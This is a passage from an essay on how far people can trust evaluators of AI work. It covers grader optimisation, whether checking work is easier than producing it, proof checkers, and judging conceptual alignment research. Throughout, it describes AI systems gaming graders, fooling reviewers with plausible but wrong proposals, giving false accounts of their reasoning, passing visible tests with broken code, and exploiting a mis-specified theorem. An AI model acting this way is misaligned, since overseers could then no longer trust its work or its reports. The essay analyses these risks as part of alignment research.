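Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, agreed that the argument matters for systems that search widely for high-scoring plans, but asked why the alternative would be safer. Every method relies on people for information about what is good, and that information can get distorted on its way into the system. The mother who hopes for value-child might instead get a child who loves challenges and enrols in harder and harder courses while his grades fall. A developer might accidentally reward an AI for producing pictures of diamonds, or for making clear, pretty stones, which could lead it to fill the world with quartz later.

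In *Alignment allows imperfect decision-influences and doesn't require robust grading*, Turner answers that values don't have to be perfect. A pupil who cares slightly more about grades and one who cares slightly more about learning will probably both do well at school. Likewise, a person obsessed with pink diamonds and one obsessed with white diamonds would both make diamonds. But a grader has to be right about every plan the actor can think of, because the actor will look for the grader's worst mistake.

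Turner adds that an agent's values guide its search for plans, whereas a grader optimiser's search works against the grader. An agent that wants diamonds and can reflect on its own thinking has a reason to avoid plans that would fool it, because being fooled leads to fewer diamonds. A grader optimiser has a reason to look for plans that would fool the grader.

This shows that some errors in values are harmless, but it doesn't address Shah's quartz example. An AI that values quartz would take just as much care not to fool itself, and would make more quartz as a result. Turner accepts that a very powerful AI with the wrong values would be deadly. Another critic similarly argued that the AI would think it had found a clever way to make diamonds, while the programmer would think it had exploited an error in what it learned.

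Shah also argued that a grader only has to be good enough that the actor can't exploit its mistakes. The grader could examine the actor's reasoning and training history as well as the finished plan, and reject any plan that would make the actor much smarter without also improving the grader. One commenter objected that grader optimisation still adds a second source of error, because the grader may misunderstand diamonds and the actor doesn't care about them. Shah replied that two small errors can be better than one large one. The disagreement is partly about whether a value or a grader is easier to get nearly right, and both sides rely mainly on thought experiments.

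Wei Dai, another participant in the discussion, pointed out that people have values and consider only a few plans at a time, yet still fall for scams and invent destructive ideologies. An AI that did as much thinking as a whole society might make such mistakes just as often. Turner agrees that value-child can make serious mistakes, and claims only that the child wouldn't go looking for them. Value-child might, for example, read about neurosurgery, decide it could make him more hardworking, and ask a friend to operate on his brain.

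Turner's argument is a good reason not to build an AI that wants approval above all else and searches widely for ways to get it. Good evaluators are still needed, because Turner's alternative also depends on rewarding the right behaviour in training, but the standard they have to meet is lower. An evaluator used only in training has to be right about what the system does there, not about every plan that a much smarter system might later invent. The experiments in the previous section suggest that many current evaluators don't meet even this lower standard.

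### Choosing submitters who care about the work

In the same discussion, Turner distinguished AI systems from applicants to charitable funders. Someone designing a system from scratch shouldn't fill it with agents that try to impress funders. But because some people already seek status and power, funders are right to make their evaluations harder to game. Funders can't design their applicants, although they have some influence over who applies and who gets chosen.

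Caring about the work doesn't stop people from gaming an application, because a scientist who believes that a project will save lives has a strong reason to oversell it. Caring does affect what the scientist does with the money. Selecting people who care therefore helps most when the funder can't supervise the work and when the grant lasts long enough that grantees don't have to start on the next application straight away.

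Applicants can easily claim to care about the research, so a funder would need to look at what they did when nobody was rewarding them. For example, it could check whether they had published failed experiments or corrected their own papers. Suppose half of all applicants care mainly about the research, and 60 per cent of them have such a record, compared with 20 per cent of the others. Three-quarters of the applicants with a record then care mainly about the research. If the funder starts rewarding these records, and half of the less committed applicants who lack one find an easy way to produce it, that share falls to half, and choosing applicants by their record is no better than choosing at random.

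A funder may do better to offer a grant that appeals mostly to people who want to do the research. Suppose an application takes 3 units of effort and is sure to succeed. The grant gives everyone a career benefit worth 4 units, and people who care about the research gain another 5 from doing it, so everyone applies. If the funder drops the prestigious title and the publicity, and this reduces the career benefit to 2, only people who care about the research will apply.

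Universities could undo this by counting the grant towards promotion. A funder that cut salaries instead would exclude people who can't afford to work for less, however much they care.

### Whether judging is easier than producing

Many people expect evaluators to cope because judging work seems easier than doing it. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, relied on this idea in *A minimal viable product for alignment* (2022). Leike proposed building an AI system just capable and trustworthy enough to make better progress on alignment than people can, then using it to solve the harder problems. Buteau's *Lessons from Jan Leike* quotes Leike as saying it was much easier to tell whether an alignment idea was promising than to come up with a good one. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), Leike wrote that judging work is easier than doing it as a very general principle, and that this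 also holds for alignment research.

In the comments on the first post, John Wentworth objected that an AI which searches for proposals that look promising will also find proposals that fool the reviewer. Of all possible ten-page documents that look like good alignment proposals, only a tiny fraction are good. Another commenter illustrated this with made-up numbers, supposing that 2²⁰⁰ texts would look promising and 2¹⁰⁰ would work. A promising text picked at random would then have about a 1 in 10³⁰ chance of working.

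Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center, replied that the same count would apply to proposals written by people, so almost all of those would be persuasive but wrong. The count holds only if the author is indifferent between good and bad proposals that look alike, and most researchers aren't. Wentworth answered that people can examine how they arrived at an idea as well as the idea itself, and that an AI could more easily present a false account of its reasoning. So the count is a reasonable warning about a system trained only for approval, but it is little evidence about one that is trying to get the answer right.

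Leike agreed that people would eventually find it very hard to tell good AI-written proposals from bad ones. He doubted the strong claim that unaided people can avoid accepting any bad proposals, but he was optimistic about the weaker claim that people with AI assistants can judge proposals better than they can write them. He added that accepting a bad proposal matters much more than rejecting a good one, because an AI can always write more proposals.

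For example, suppose one proposal in 1,000 is good. If a lenient reviewer accepts 90 per cent of good proposals and 1 per cent of bad ones, only about 8 per cent of the approved proposals will be good. If a strict reviewer accepts 10 per cent of good proposals and 0.001 per cent of bad ones, about 91 per cent will be good. The strict reviewer has to read about 10,000 proposals for each good one accepted, compared with about 1,100 for the lenient reviewer. The 91 per cent figure also depends on the strict reviewer continuing to accept only 0.001 per cent of bad proposals. If the AI learns which bad proposals get through, it can submit more of them and raise that rate.

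Christiano thought the difficulty of judging depends on the field. People recognise good work in mathematics and physics far more easily than they produce it, and alignment research may fall between those fields and fields that rely on complicated judgement. Wentworth replied that judging is easy in mathematics and physics because people there have found precise definitions of what they study, which alignment researchers mostly lack. Christiano answered that a good definition is itself easier to recognise than to invent.

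Another commenter used cryptography to argue that people are too easily persuaded. Designing the widely used cipher AES may have taken only about a tenth as much effort as learning what makes a cipher secure, and nobody has yet proved that AES is secure. The reply was that recognising a good cipher, or a successful attack on one, is still easier than coming up with either. Both points can be true, because judging a cipher became easy only after cryptographers had spent decades learning how to attack ciphers. Alignment researchers have had much less time to learn how proposals fail.

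### Sending back what nobody can check

Wentworth (2022) returned to the question in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*. People often base the intuition that verification is easier on problems in a class called NP, such as solving equations, where a solution may be hard to find but is easy to check. These problems are in NP because their solutions are easy to check. Wentworth's counterexample is the task of writing a program that eventually stops. Such a program is easy to write, but no method can tell for every program whether it will stop.

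One commenter answered that the person who asked for the program can send back any that they can't understand. Someone who wants a pile of sand more than six inches tall doesn't need to measure a pile of 6.0000001 inches, because they can ask for a taller one. A funder that gives no credit for needlessly uncheckable claims applies the same rule. It will lose some good projects, especially in fields where hardly anything can be checked. The rule also fails against a program that looks simple but hides a trick.

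The commenter also argued that reviewing papers and detecting fraud take less work than writing papers or committing fraud. Wentworth replied that this is true only because reviewers aren't expected to catch everything. The trials at the *BMJ*, where reviewers missed most of the planted errors, support this. The commenter thought delegation needs only a meaningful chance of catching each error. That is reasonable when errors are easy to fix or penalties deter them, but not when one missed error could be disastrous.

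A more promising suggestion in the exchange was to have one AI criticise another's work. A security flaw may take weeks to find, but a programmer can usually confirm it quickly once someone points it out. Developers could check how often this holds by collecting flaws that experts still can't confirm after hearing an explanation. Wentworth doubted that people would notice such cases, and cited juries, which often reach unreliable verdicts even though lawyers on each side point out the other's mistakes. Another commenter asked how anyone would know when to stop looking for flaws, because a critic that has run out of objections hasn't shown that the work is correct.

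### Making work easier to check

An evaluator can do some of the work of checking before anyone submits anything. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei compares how hard tasks are to do with how hard they are to check. A sudoku takes much longer to solve than to check, while checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them. Proposing a diet of bison and broccoli takes seconds, but finding out whether it is healthy takes years. Wei points out that people can make a task easier to check by preparing an answer key or a thorough set of tests in advance.

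Wei expects AI to learn a task more easily if the task has five properties: people agree on what a good solution is, they can check solutions quickly, they can check large numbers of them, the checks track quality closely, and people can rank solutions by quality. Wei predicted that within a few years AI would solve every solvable problem that has all five.

A check that tracks quality closely is the hardest of these to arrange. *SpecBench* showed that coding agents can pass nearly all the tests they can see and still produce programs that don't work. Fast, inexpensive but incomplete tests also speed up training, and the AI may learn how to pass them faster than it learns anything else.

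### A proof checker

A mathematical proof checker is the strongest case of an evaluator that works even if the submitter can't be trusted. The author writes a proof in a formal language, and the checker accepts it only if every step follows from definitions, axioms and earlier results by fixed rules. These rules are the same whether the author had one brilliant idea or tried a trillion random variations. Searching harder improves the chance of finding a valid proof, but the checker still rejects any proof with an invalid step.

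In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. The newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026) that he had found it with the company's AI, Claude. The proof was 17 million lines long in the formal language Lean, and reading it at one line per second for eight hours a day would take about 590 days. The Lean and Mathlib communities reported in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) that they had certified the proof the day after its release, following several independent checks. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician outside the company, confirmed the result in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) with further computer checks, which also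 covered a later version of only 76,000 lines.

People still have to check that the formal statement matches what they meant. Suppose someone asks an AI to prove Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but accidentally defines "prime" to include every odd number. The AI can write each even number as 1 plus an odd number, and the checker will correctly accept this useless proof. An AI rewarded for every accepted proof will tend to find such slips. But a person can guard against them by reading the statement and the definitions it uses, which are far shorter than the proof. Mathematicians have long agreed on what the Riemann hypothesis means, which makes its formal statement easier to check. The checking software could also have bugs, which is a good reason to use several independent checkers.

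The proof checker only tests whether a theorem follows, so an institution that paid for each verified theorem would get a lot of trivial ones. The checker also isn't a counterexample to Turner's argument, because a proof contains everything needed to check it. A grader of real-world plans has to predict what each plan will cause, and a clever actor can exploit mistakes in those predictions.

### A conceptual research proposal

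In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith asks which kinds of alignment research people could judge well enough to hand over to AI. He distinguishes three kinds by how people evaluate them.

| Kind of research | How people judge it | Example from alignment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Improving a number | A clear measurement | Reducing how often a model cheats on tests |
| Normal science | Experiments, predictions and mathematics | Testing whether a model fakes good behaviour during training |
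| Conceptual research | Thinking and arguing about it | Describing a new way in which AI could become dangerous |

Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about the first two kinds, because people have a good record of judging such work and companies have strong reasons to automate it in other fields. Conceptual research is more worrying, because philosophers and futurists often disagree for decades, and alignment researchers disagree about which existing work in their field is good.

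Suppose an AI argues that systems trained by a certain method will stay honest after they become much smarter than the people who supervise them. Nobody can test this claim by experiment yet, and no computer program can verify the argument. A reviewer can look for contradictions and ask other AI systems for objections. If neither the reviewer nor those systems find a serious flaw, the argument may be sound, or it may be persuasive enough that they missed the flaw.

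The reviewer can also consider where the proposal came from. Carlsmith gives the example of a detective who believes a suspect's alibi because it is detailed, consistent and hard for an ordinary person to invent. The same alibi would be much weaker evidence from a superintelligent suspect. People also trust a colleague's argument partly because they have reason to think the colleague is trying to get it right. With an AI, they would need evidence of this from its behaviour in other tasks or from studying its internal workings.

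Carlsmith suggests several ways to test whether people can judge such work with AI assistance. Researchers could keep recent results in string theory out of an AI's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields can use the AI to reach the same results. They could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and measure how many more mistakes people find with AI help. Finally, they could train an AI on easy problems and test it on harder ones that people can still check, to learn whether good behaviour carries over to work that nobody can judge. This last test fails if the AI is deliberately misleading the researchers.

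A commenter on Leike's post also suggested training an AI to imitate existing alignment research instead of rewarding it for impressing reviewers. This would remove much of the pressure to fool them, for the same reason that a quantiliser is safer than a system that always picks the highest score. The AI might greatly speed up research, but its training would do less to push it toward ideas better than those it copied.

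Carlsmith prefers to automate experimental research first, then use it to improve the methods for judging conceptual research. He is cautiously optimistic that the first AI able to do all of this at the level of top experts won't require major conceptual advances. But the case for trusting that AI would be partly a conceptual argument, which people would have to judge without its help. The stakes are also higher than in ordinary AI research, where a developer loses some time and money if a reviewer wrongly approves an idea for making a model more capable. If reviewers accept a mistaken argument that a dangerous system is safe, there may be no chance to try again.

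Translating the proposal into mathematics would help with only part of this. A proof checker could confirm that a system meeting certain conditions will never deceive its users, as the formal statement defines deception. People would still have to decide whether that definition covers everything they mean by deception, and whether the real system meets the conditions. They can check a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis against one that mathematicians already agree on, but no agreed statement exists for a claim about honest AI, so judging the formal statement could be most of the work.
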